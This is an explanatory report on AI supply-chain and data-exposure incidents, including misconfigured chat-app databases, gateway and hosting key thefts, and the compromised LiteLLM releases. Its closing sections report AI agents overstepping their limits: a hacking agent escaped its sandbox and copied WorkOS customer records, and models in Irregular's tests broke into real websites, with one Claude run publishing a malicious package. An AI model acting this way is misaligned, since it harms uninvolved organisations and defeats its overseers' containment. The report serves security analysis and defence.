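A business that uses an aggregator is in much the same position as the man. Tarrow, which uses a gateway, is better off because it has its own contract with each model provider. But if the gateway keeps logs, how long they are kept depends on the gateway's terms, and a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI would not apply to those logs.

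An intermediary can also improve privacy, as Duck.ai does by hiding users' IP addresses from model providers. This works only if the intermediary itself stores little user data, but many wrapper apps store all the data they receive.

### Chat & Ask AI and other consumer apps

Codeway claims that its app, Chat & Ask AI, has more than 50 million users. In January 2026, a security researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read other people's conversations in the app's database, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

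Codeway had built the app on Google's Firebase, which includes a login system and storage. The developer writes rules for who can read which records. Codeway had set these rules up wrongly, so any "authenticated" user could reach the storage, and Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become one. The rules didn't check whether the records belonged to the person who had logged in. McHire's server had failed to make a similar check.

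The files held each user's complete chat history with timestamps, the name the user had given the chatbot, and the model they had chosen. Some users had asked for help with suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) notes that the database also held data from users of Codeway's other apps.

Harry said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, but he extracted and analysed only about a million messages from 60,000 users. That sample averages roughly 17 messages per user, compared with 12 or fewer in the totals. These averages are close enough to make the totals plausible, but the totals still come from a single researcher, and the 25 million accounts may belong to fewer people.

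Harry reported the fault to Codeway on 20 January and says the company fixed it in all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that the database may have been open for a long time before that. Codeway did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Millions of peoples privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach*. The app's website had promised "enterprise-grade security" and cited its SSL certification. SSL encrypts data in transit but does not control who can access a database.

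Harry then built a tool to look for the same weakness in other apps. Hackread reports that he tested 200 iPhone apps and found the weakness in 103, just over half. That rate may not hold for AI apps in general, because he may have started with apps he thought likely to have it. Even so, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the same mistake in 103 apps. Firebase's defaults probably contributed, much as Vercel's optional "sensitive" setting did.

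Reports of the scan give very different totals. Hackread mentions tens of millions of exposed files. The blog post *Chat & Ask AI Leaked 300 Million Messages From 25 Million Users* (2026), by Intelligibberish, gives 406 million files and records across nearly 200 AI apps, citing Firehound, a public registry where Harry published his findings. Both can be right if the larger total includes individual database records. In that case, Chat & Ask AI's messages might make up most of it, and the typical app in the scan would have exposed much less.

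A similar exposure at Vyro AI, a Pakistani developer of chat and image apps, had become public in September 2025. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected server that was collecting live logs from three of the company's apps, ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) gives the size of the logs as 116 gigabytes.

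The 150 million downloads Vyro claims cover all of its apps over their whole history, while the server held only a few days of logs at a time, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people were exposed. Chatly had just over 100,000 downloads on Google Play, as Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) notes, and ImagineArt more than 10 million.

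Deleting logs after a few days limited the harm less than it normally would, because the logs included the tokens that kept users logged in. A thief could have used a token from a recent log to open a user's account and read months of older chats, or to buy AI credits at the user's expense. Someone who returned to the server every few days could also have collected far more logs than it held at any one time.

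The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal run by Bondu, which makes a talking AI toy. Anyone with a Gmail account could log in and read more than 50,000 children's chat logs until the company fixed the flaw. As with Chat & Ask AI, the portal treated any valid login as permission to read everything.

### 302.ai's open storage

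Cybernews reported in October 2026 that 302.ai had left 22.72 terabytes of data in a publicly accessible area of Microsoft's cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of the 17.6 million files (less than one percent) were chat logs, and that images, video and audio took up nearly all of the space.

The chat logs are still the most revealing part. Each could include the user's prompts, the answers, the model used, the time and the cost. In some, people had typed their date of birth, contact details or home address. There were also more than 26,000 compressed archives containing conversation summaries and attachments, along with documents that someone seemed to have uploaded for private analysis.

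Several logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name. The manufacturer rented its model access through 302.ai, an aggregator, which kept a copy of the chats. Customers who wrote to the chatbot probably did not know that 302.ai existed, and so could not have assessed the risk. The exposed data was in 302.ai's own storage, and nothing suggests a breach at any of the companies whose models it resells.

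302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain how it had happened.

The researchers found no evidence that criminals had opened or downloaded the files, but outsiders usually can't see such access. 302.ai could tell more reliably from its access logs, if it kept them.

### OpenCode Console

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its maker, Anomaly, also runs OpenCode Console, a gateway that lets a team share access to AI models. Console stores each team's provider keys and attaches them to requests, so individual members never see them (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*).

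On 17 October 2026, OpenCode announced a breach from the night before. It told affected customers by email that someone had got into "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and that keys stored in their workspaces might have leaked. OpenCode said these customers made up 1.4 percent of Console users and had all linked outside model providers.

It has not published how many people the 1.4 percent represents. OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that number covers the whole coding agent. Dax Raad, one of Anomaly's founders, said the breach involved only Console, so taking 1.4 percent of 13 million would give far too high a number.

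Keys stored on a system close to retirement are at risk because its owner has moved most of the work elsewhere and may watch it less closely. A thief who breaks into the old system can take keys that OpenAI still accepts, unless someone has deleted the old copies or the customer has replaced the keys. OpenCode has not explained how the intruder got in.

Someone used the keys to run up charges on customers' accounts. According to *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026), one user reported $400 in unauthorised charges from Anthropic, and another reported a bill of about €200 from Google, which had suspended the project for excessive use. *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (新智元, 2026) describes one loss of more than $1,700 and adds that the thief's spending triggered automatic top-ups for some users. These figures come from complaints that customers posted online, and people who lost nothing had little reason to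 post, so the average loss can't be estimated from them.

Some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before they heard from OpenCode. Like CircleCI, a gateway operator can't see when stolen keys are used on other companies' systems.

OpenCode linked the incident to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Copying a leading model this way may take millions of answers, which are expensive, and a provider may notice and block a single account that requests them all. Stolen keys solve both problems because other people pay and the requests are spread across many ordinary-looking accounts.

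OpenCode didn't publish any evidence for this or name a suspect, and said it could not share more while it was still dealing with the incident. The bills, including one for $1,700, fit the explanation, but they would look much the same if the thief had been reselling access, the LLMjacking that Fireworks reported. The prompts would be better evidence, because a distiller tends to send long, systematic series of questions, while a reseller's customers ask about whatever they need. The model providers are in the best position to check, and OpenCode said it was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the response.

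Key holders had several things to do. Poireault summarises advice from the security firm Safeguard, which for Tarrow would mean:

1. List every key that anyone at Tarrow had ever stored in Console, including those added by other administrators.
2. Check each provider's usage and billing records from 16 October onwards, and earlier if possible.
3. Create new keys with spending limits, then revoke the old ones, even if nobody seems to have misused them.
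4. Put the new keys into every program, build pipeline and laptop that used the old ones.
5. Test the old keys to make sure they no longer work.

Lydia Hallie of Anthropic said the company had revoked every Claude key it suspected had leaked. This stopped the spending but also cut off any other program that used the same keys.

OpenCode told customers that anyone who had not received an email was unaffected. Safeguard advised them to review their keys anyway. That advice seems sensible a day after a break-in, since Notion, for example, took several days to learn that the data it lost at Fireworks included customers' chats.

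### Keeping keys and conversations in one place

The usual argument for a gateway is convenience. Tarrow can switch models by changing a setting and see each team's spending in one place. An aggregator also replaces several contracts and invoices with one. Gateways have a security benefit too, since teams without one often give each engineer a copy of the keys.

| Event | Engineers have copies of the keys | A gateway holds the keys |
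|---|---|---|
| An engineer leaves | Tarrow should replace every key she had | Tarrow closes her gateway account |
| Malware infects a laptop | The thief gets the provider keys | The thief gets one gateway login, which Tarrow can cancel |
| An engineer pastes his credential into a support case | A provider key leaks | One gateway login leaks |
| An intruder breaks into the gateway company | No effect | The thief may get Tarrow's keys, along with those of many other teams |

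The first three events are probably much more common than the last, so a gateway should mean fewer leaks. But a leak from the gateway exposes all of Tarrow's providers at once, and Tarrow can do little to prevent it. The gateway is also a more attractive target than any one of its customers.

A company that avoids gateways can still lose its AI keys through its hosting provider. Railway hosts apps, and its customers store keys there as environment variables. In October 2026, attackers decrypted variables from at most 1.85 percent of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* by Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026). The attackers got in through a previously unknown flaw in Railway's build system, as TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports. Railway estimated the unauthorised AI charges at $740,000, a figure The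 Hacker News' *Railway Says Stolen Customer AI Keys Led to $740,000* (2026) also gives.

That total averages only about $7 per workspace across the 100,000 workspaces, but many of them probably held no AI keys, so the losses must have fallen on a smaller group. Customers may have to cover these losses themselves. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, declined to give refunds. A thief who steals a key to such an account can use whichever of those models is worth most to him.

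Tarrow could instead run gateway software on its own servers. Then no outside operator would hold its keys or see its messages, and a thief would have to attack Tarrow specifically. But Tarrow would have to do the operator's security work itself, and some companies don't even change the default master key. The Hacker News describes a playbook, found in the records of attackers who used AI agents, that includes the default master key of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program. If an administrator never changes that key, anyone who looks it up can get into the gateway. For a small company without security staff, a well-run outside gateway may well be safer.

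Safeguard also advises giving the gateway its own restricted key, which can limit Tarrow's losses with either kind. Anthropic similarly recommends a separate key for each purpose. Tarrow can cap the bill by setting a spending limit on the gateway's key.

Apps and gateways have less reason to store conversations in the same place as keys. A gateway needs the keys to work, but it can forward a message without keeping it. Teams turn on logging to find faults or track quality, and they could often manage with a few days of logs, or with records of cost and errors that leave out the text. A wrapper app has a better reason to keep chats, because people expect to find yesterday's conversation when they open the app on a new phone. The developer could still store the history only on the user's device unless the user asks to sync it. Users who lost their phones would lose any unsynced chats, but a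 mistake in the developer's database rules would expose far fewer conversations.

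## Compromised packages and build tools in AI software

Tarrow could run gateway software on its own servers, but it would still be relying on other people's code. In March 2026, attackers published two altered releases of LiteLLM, a gateway program that companies also build into their own software as a Python package. These releases collected passwords and keys from the computers that ran them.

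### How a package gets into a product

Tarrow's engineers keep a list of the packages their refund assistant needs, including LiteLLM. Whenever they change the assistant, the build pipeline downloads the listed packages from public registries (PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript). It then runs tests and a security scanner, assembles the program and sends it to Tarrow's servers. Any package or tool that runs in the pipeline can usually read the pipeline's credentials, as Codecov's altered script did in 2021.

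Each package depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. The pipeline downloads them all, so Tarrow runs code written by people its engineers have never heard of.

An engineer can pin a package by naming the exact version to use. Otherwise, the pipeline usually takes the newest compatible version. Tarrow's Tuesday build of its assistant can then contain different code from Monday's, even though nobody at Tarrow changed anything. FutureSearch, a research company, checked 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88 percent would have accepted the altered releases.

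### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, seem to have reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws:

1. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials over the next few days. It did not cancel all the old ones at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua thinks the attackers could have used an old credential to read the new ones.
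2. On 19 March, the attackers published an altered version of Trivy. They also replaced nearly all the existing versions of an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, as Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes. The altered code collected credentials from the pipelines that ran it.
3. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the scanner shared an environment with the release steps, where LiteLLM kept its publishing credentials as environment variables. They run LiteLLM as chief executive and technology chief.
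4. On 24 March, the attackers used a stolen credential to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 at 10:52.

The third step is the least certain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of the pipeline's logs from 19 to 24 March and found only the clean version of Trivy. It also found that LiteLLM didn't use the GitHub add-on. A developer or another job may have run the altered Trivy instead, but Boost Security could not confirm this. The evidence that the same people were behind both attacks is better, because the malicious code in Trivy and LiteLLM contained an identical encryption key.

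Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the altered LiteLLM release by accident. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that he was testing a Cursor plugin when his computer ran out of memory. The plugin had brought in LiteLLM as a dependency of a dependency.

Someone posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers closed it using a LiteLLM maintainer's account and posted dozens of meaningless comments on it to hide it. They used the same account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public, including some that appeared to be for customers' live installations.

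### Why LiteLLM was a valuable target

An attacker who compromises a gateway such as LiteLLM can get a company's keys for several model providers at once. The altered LiteLLM releases collected much more than AI keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* lists environment variables, database passwords, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and the keys engineers use to log in to servers. Snyk also lists cryptocurrency wallets.

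Boost Security counted over 230 secrets available to a single job in LiteLLM's pipeline, the one that ran the scanner. They included keys for dozens of AI services. Some of the names on the list look like ordinary settings, so the number of usable secrets was probably lower.

### How long the releases were available, and to how many

LiteLLM said the altered releases were available for about 40 minutes, FutureSearch said 46 minutes and Snyk said about three hours. The best figure comes from PyPI, which controls the downloads. Its *Incident Report* on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI stopped offering the package. The two shorter figures can't be right if PyPI's timeline is correct, because PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload.

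LiteLLM also told users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. That window is longer because it runs until the company had confirmed that the releases were deleted, well after the quarantine.

The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46-minute window (Willison, 2026), while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. PyPI's total averages about 780 a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM in a normal week. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 percent of installations were taking whatever version was newest.

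Neither total is a count of victims. A pipeline that starts from an empty machine downloads its packages again on every run, so a company that builds its software 200 times a day can account for 200 downloads. Security researchers also download packages to study them. The totals can also understate how many machines received an altered package, because a company can download it once and copy it to hundreds of servers. Each victim's losses depend on which secrets the code could reach.

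In August, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident log, gave a larger figure of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines affected. The pipeline count is more than three times the number of downloads. Some pipelines may have used copies stored inside their companies, but the count probably also includes many that were only at risk.

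### Mercor's statement and Lapsus$'s claims

About a week after the altered releases appeared, the AI recruiting company Mercor became the first organisation to publicly confirm that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes its statement that it was one of thousands of affected firms. Mercor told Fortune that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it.

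In that statement, Mercor linked the breach to LiteLLM but didn't explain how it installed an altered release or which credentials it lost. The statement is also weak evidence for "thousands" of victims, because Mercor had no obvious way to count them and had some reason to present itself as one of many.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the group listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The intruder reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that gives staff remote access to a company's private network.

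These claims would fit together if the altered LiteLLM had collected the Tailscale credential from a Mercor machine and TeamPCP had passed it to Lapsus$. Such a handover is plausible because Boost Security saw members of the wider Lapsus$ community on Telegram supporting TeamPCP's operation. Mercor's published statements don't confirm the route or the amount of data.

The possible harm to the AI companies that use Mercor is even less certain. Fortune cited unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and secret projects. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), another machine-written entry, records that Meta halted its work with Mercor. A pause would be a sensible precaution whether or not the thieves had Meta's data.

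### OpenAI and Mistral

Altered packages reached OpenAI twice in the spring of 2026. The first, on 31 March, was Axios, a JavaScript package. The second came from TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, in an attack that began on 11 May. OpenAI described the incidents in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

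| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| How it reached OpenAI | An automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran it | Two employees' computers downloaded it |
| What it could reach | The certificate that identifies Mac apps as OpenAI's | Some internal code repositories, which held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps |
| What it took | Probably nothing | A limited number of credentials from the repositories |
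| What OpenAI replaced | The Mac signing certificate | All credentials in the affected repositories, and the signing certificates |
| Deadline for Mac users to update | 8 May | 12 June |

Someone who stole the signing certificate could make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI thinks the malicious Axios code probably failed to steal the certificate because of the order in which the job's steps ran. Replacing the certificate was reasonable because this is an inference. OpenAI found no misuse of its certificates after either incident, and no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

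OpenAI left the old certificates valid for about a month each time, because cancelling them at once could have stopped people from opening its Mac apps. In the meantime, it arranged for new apps signed with the old certificates to fail Apple's checks. Someone could still have run a fake app by overriding Apple's warning.

OpenAI blamed the Axios incident on two settings in its signing job, which identified a tool by a label that its owner could move to different code and accepted newly published packages without a waiting period. OpenAI then sped up a company-wide rollout of protections that included a minimum age for packages. The two computers in the TanStack incident had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have blocked the download.

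The attack on TanStack also altered a Python package made by another AI laboratory, Mistral. LiteLLM's list of incident reports describes malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of Mistral's package. This endangered Mistral's customers, just as an attacker endangered Cursor's users by altering copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of using the package.

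### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious release, 1.107.0. This time its official pipeline built and signed it.

The trouble began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that on 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The token gave full control of every repository, although the agents only needed to propose code changes.

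The attacker used it to collect tokens from two engineers, then pointed the release pipeline at a malicious copy of LiteLLM. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. To release more often, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

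PyPI offered the release for just under two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security firm Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run, which suggests LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, but nobody has identified the October attacker.

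### What each defence would have stopped

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM pins Trivy | Might have kept the altered scanner out of the pipeline | No effect |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | The attackers would have had no lasting credential to upload with | No effect, because the attacker controlled the pipeline |
| Signed provenance | Customers could have rejected releases from outside the official pipeline | No effect, because the official pipeline made the release |
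| Customers pin LiteLLM | They would have stayed on a clean version | Same |
| Customers wait three days before installing | PyPI would have removed the releases first | Same |

Pinning works best when it specifies a package's exact contents as well as its version number. TeamPCP changed the code behind existing version labels for Trivy's add-on, so a pipeline that requested an existing version could still get malicious code. A lock file solves this by recording a fingerprint of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. But a lock file created after the LiteLLM attack can't help, because the altered package matched the fingerprint that PyPI published for it. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because it used pinned versions.

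Short-lived credentials would have interrupted the March attack between the theft and the upload. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project names the pipeline that may publish it, and PyPI gives that pipeline a temporary token for each release. A thief who copies the pipeline's environment variables finds no permanent publishing password. The March attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, so they might have tried to start an official release instead. The October attacker used that approach after LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers.

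Signed provenance is a record of which repository and pipeline produced a package, with a signature that customers can check. The March attackers uploaded their releases directly to PyPI, so the releases would have lacked this record. But LiteLLM was not yet using signed provenance, so its customers had no reason to find a missing record suspicious. In October, checking the release's origin would have traced it to LiteLLM's real pipeline. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, which makes the means of signing harder to steal but wouldn't stop someone who controls the pipeline.

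Of these defences, only delayed adoption would have protected customers in both cases without requiring them to pin a version. But it can also delay security fixes, so two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt those fixes from the delay by default.

If everyone waited to install new releases, though, there might be nobody to notice a problem. McMahon found the March release only because he had installed it and it crashed his computer. But security researchers also scan new packages as they appear. When TeamPCP altered the Telnyx package three days after LiteLLM, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, well within a three-day delay.

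Aqua and LiteLLM might have prevented the two LiteLLM attacks much earlier by cancelling credentials they already knew were at risk. Aqua replaced its credentials in stages, and LiteLLM removed a published key without cancelling it. Companies have a reason to put off cancelling every old credential at once, because doing so can stop builds and releases until engineers install the new ones. After the October attack, LiteLLM decided to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker could reach.

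## How added integrations and shared suppliers raise the risk

LiteLLM is only one of the suppliers behind Tarrow's refund assistant, and attackers could break into any of them in a given year. Each supplier Tarrow adds raises the chance of at least one break-in. The harm from a break-in depends on what the supplier can access and who else uses it.

### The chance of at least one compromise

Suppose each of n suppliers has the same chance, p, of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none is compromised is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

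With p at 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the model gives:

| Suppliers | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |

The results depend heavily on p, the chance that any one supplier is compromised. With 50 suppliers, the chance of at least one compromise is 22 percent if p is 0.5 percent and 92 percent if p is 5 percent. Tarrow can't look up the true value of p for its own suppliers, so the model is better for comparing choices than for forecasting.

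For a company with dozens of suppliers, the average number of compromises is a more useful measure than the chance of at least one, which understates the risk from later additions. An eleventh supplier raises that chance by 1.6 percentage points and a fifty-first by only 0.7, because with 50 suppliers at least one compromise is already likely. But the fifty-first adds as many compromises on average as the eleventh.

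### What each supplier can reach

A count of suppliers gives a newsletter service the same weight as a CRM connector. Suppose nine of Tarrow's ten suppliers hold only business contacts, and a break-in at any one of them would cost Tarrow $10,000. The tenth is the connector with the CRM token, and a break-in there would cost $1 million. These amounts are invented too.

Multiplying each cost by 2 percent gives an average yearly loss of $1,800 from the nine small suppliers together and $20,000 from the connector. If Tarrow drops five of the small suppliers, its chance of a compromise falls from 18 to 10 percent, but its average yearly loss falls by only $1,000. Narrowing the connector's token so that a thief could do only a tenth of the damage would reduce it by $18,000.

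An added integration can raise the risk without adding a supplier. If Tarrow gives the same connector access to its email, where a break-in would cost another $1 million, it still has ten suppliers and an 18 percent chance of a compromise, but its average loss nearly doubles, to $41,800.

Customers of the same supplier can face very different losses. Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident to Fireworks AI, as David notes, but only Cursor ended up distributing malicious code.

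### When companies share a supplier

The model also assumes that compromises are independent, but they often aren't. Ten companies might each use a different login supplier, or they might all use the same one. In both cases, each supplier again has a 2 percent chance of a compromise, and a compromise harms all its customers.

| | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims in a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
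| Chance of at least one victim | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of five or more victims | Less than one in a million | 2% |
| Chance of ten victims | Practically zero | 2% |

When the ten companies share one supplier, a year with no victims is more likely than if each used its own, but a compromise of that supplier affects all ten. Each company's risk is 2 percent either way, so it has little reason to avoid the popular supplier. The difference matters more to people who depend on several of the companies, and to the supplier's staff, who would have to answer ten worried customers at once.

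Sharing a supplier may also change p, the chance that the supplier is compromised. A supplier with many customers is a better target, but it can also afford a larger security team than ten small suppliers could. If the shared supplier's chance of a compromise were only 1 percent, each company would be safer and the average number of victims would halve. But there would still be a 1 percent chance of losing all ten together, which is almost impossible with separate suppliers. The shared supplier could therefore be a sensible choice for each company and still expose the industry to many more victims in a bad year.

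Several of a company's suppliers can also be compromised at about the same time. Many victims of the Drift thefts sold software to other businesses, so the thieves could have hit several of one customer's suppliers within the same ten days. One compromise can also cause another, as the altered version of Trivy probably did at LiteLLM. In both cases, multiplying the suppliers' individual probabilities of compromise greatly understates the chance of several break-ins at once.

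### Suppliers' own suppliers

Tarrow chose its ten suppliers, but each of them has suppliers too. If each has ten, and no company appears twice, Tarrow depends on 110 companies. Putting 110 into the formula gives an 89 percent chance of at least one compromise.

That is too pessimistic, because most break-ins at a supplier's supplier would never reach Tarrow's data. If one in ten did, Tarrow's yearly chance of harm would be 33 percent, compared with 18 percent from its direct suppliers alone. Many of the 110 would also be the same few cloud and software companies, which shortens the list but brings back the problem of shared suppliers.

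The breach at Klue, which sells information about companies' competitors, involved both integrations and a shared supplier. In June 2026, an intruder got into the systems that connect Klue to its customers' software and accessed the customers' sales data in Salesforce and elsewhere. According to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026), the security companies Huntress and Tanium were among those affected. A Huntress customer's contact details could have been in that data even if the customer had never heard of Klue.

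Customers can trace some of these connections. Mixpanel's *Subprocessor List* (2026), for example, covers the companies that process customers' personal information for its services. But customers have to know about Mixpanel to look there, and such a list needn't include the developers of Mixpanel's software packages.

### WorkOS, a login supplier to AI companies

WorkOS supplies other companies' products with business login features, including single sign-on, which lets employees use one work account for many products. In October 2026, an AI agent copied records from a tool used by WorkOS's sales staff.

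WorkOS named OpenAI, Cursor and Vercel as users in a sponsor's message on Gruber's (2025) blog. OpenAI (2025) listed WorkOS as a subprocessor for the business and education versions of ChatGPT, for customers who chose to use it. At least 3,000 companies use WorkOS, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

The sales tool combined records from WorkOS's CRM, support desk and customer messages. The exposed data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. It also included details of how customers used WorkOS's products and whether their login connections were working. A few support messages contained the email addresses of customers' users.

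WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) sets out four gaps in the tool's protection:

| Gap | What followed |
|---|---|
| The tool was open to the internet | Anyone who found its interface for programs could send it requests |
| It accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines | The agent could log in |
| It had no limit on how fast a program could make requests | The agent copied records in bulk on 30 October |
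| Monitoring missed the agent's first visit on 25 October | WorkOS noticed only five days later, after the copying had ended |

Closing the tool to the internet would probably have stopped the agent, regardless of the other three. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger protections, but not this one. OpenCode's stolen keys were also on an old system that the company was retiring.

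An employee discovered the intrusion after noticing unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS blocked internet access to the tool that day and began notifying customers on 2 November. At that point it knew only that someone had used an AI-assisted hacking framework, which its chief executive identified as ARTEX. Attackers had already used ARTEX against South Korean banks, so customers had good reason to suspect criminals.

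A security researcher then contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been using ARTEX to measure how well AI agents can hack, and said the agent had escaped its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS by accident. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence that the agent was the researcher's. There is weaker evidence that the researcher deleted the data and did not share it, because WorkOS cites only the researcher's own confirmation. Neither WorkOS nor the researcher has publicly explained how the agent got out.

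It isn't public which AI companies WorkOS notified, and neither of its bulletins names a customer or gives a number. Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Perplexity and Snowflake as customers but gives no evidence that the agent took any of their records. Antipov writes that the number of affected organisations was unknown.

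The incident was also much milder than a compromise of the login service itself would have been. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported no evidence of access to the company's live services, and the forensics firm later confirmed that only sales and support data was affected. An intruder who controlled the login service might have been able to enter many customers' products as their users, whereas one with the sales records, as with the Mixpanel file, would still have to deceive someone at the customer.

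### Irregular, a shared testing supplier

In August 2026, news reports connected incidents at three AI companies to Irregular, a start-up that tests how well their models can hack. The companies' models had broken into other organisations during tests. A reader could wrongly conclude from the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) that someone had broken into the three companies through Irregular.

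Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the main test scenario:

1. Irregular simulated a company and told the model to help a malicious employee reach its database.
2. It made up a name for the company, but a real website had the same name. Irregular's checks had missed it.
3. The test environment had internet access by mistake.
4. In a handful of runs, the model went to the real website, took it for part of the exercise and broke in. Some models extracted credentials and reached a live database.

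OpenAI (2026) adds that its models had been told they had no internet access. The break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of similar activity.

A fourth company, Google, later confirmed similar incidents. Willison (2026) has collected the companies' statements:

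| Company | First public | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Reached outside systems in six test runs, which it grouped into three incidents |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a real website, then used credentials found there |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a security flaw at another company |
| Google | 18 September | Got into three companies' systems in May |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports Anthropic's fourth incident. Adding up the table would not give the number of victims, because four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same organisation, and models from different companies may have attacked the same website, since they took the same test. Irregular's description may also be incomplete, as it mentions two real sites, while Google alone reported three companies.

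The people harmed had no part in the tests. OpenAI reported that Irregular had found no effect beyond the website's own data. Google said its model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real. In Anthropic's most serious case, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude obtained credentials from one system, which belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. Irregular hosted the environment for some of Anthropic's tests, but it is unclear from Willison's account whether this was one of them.

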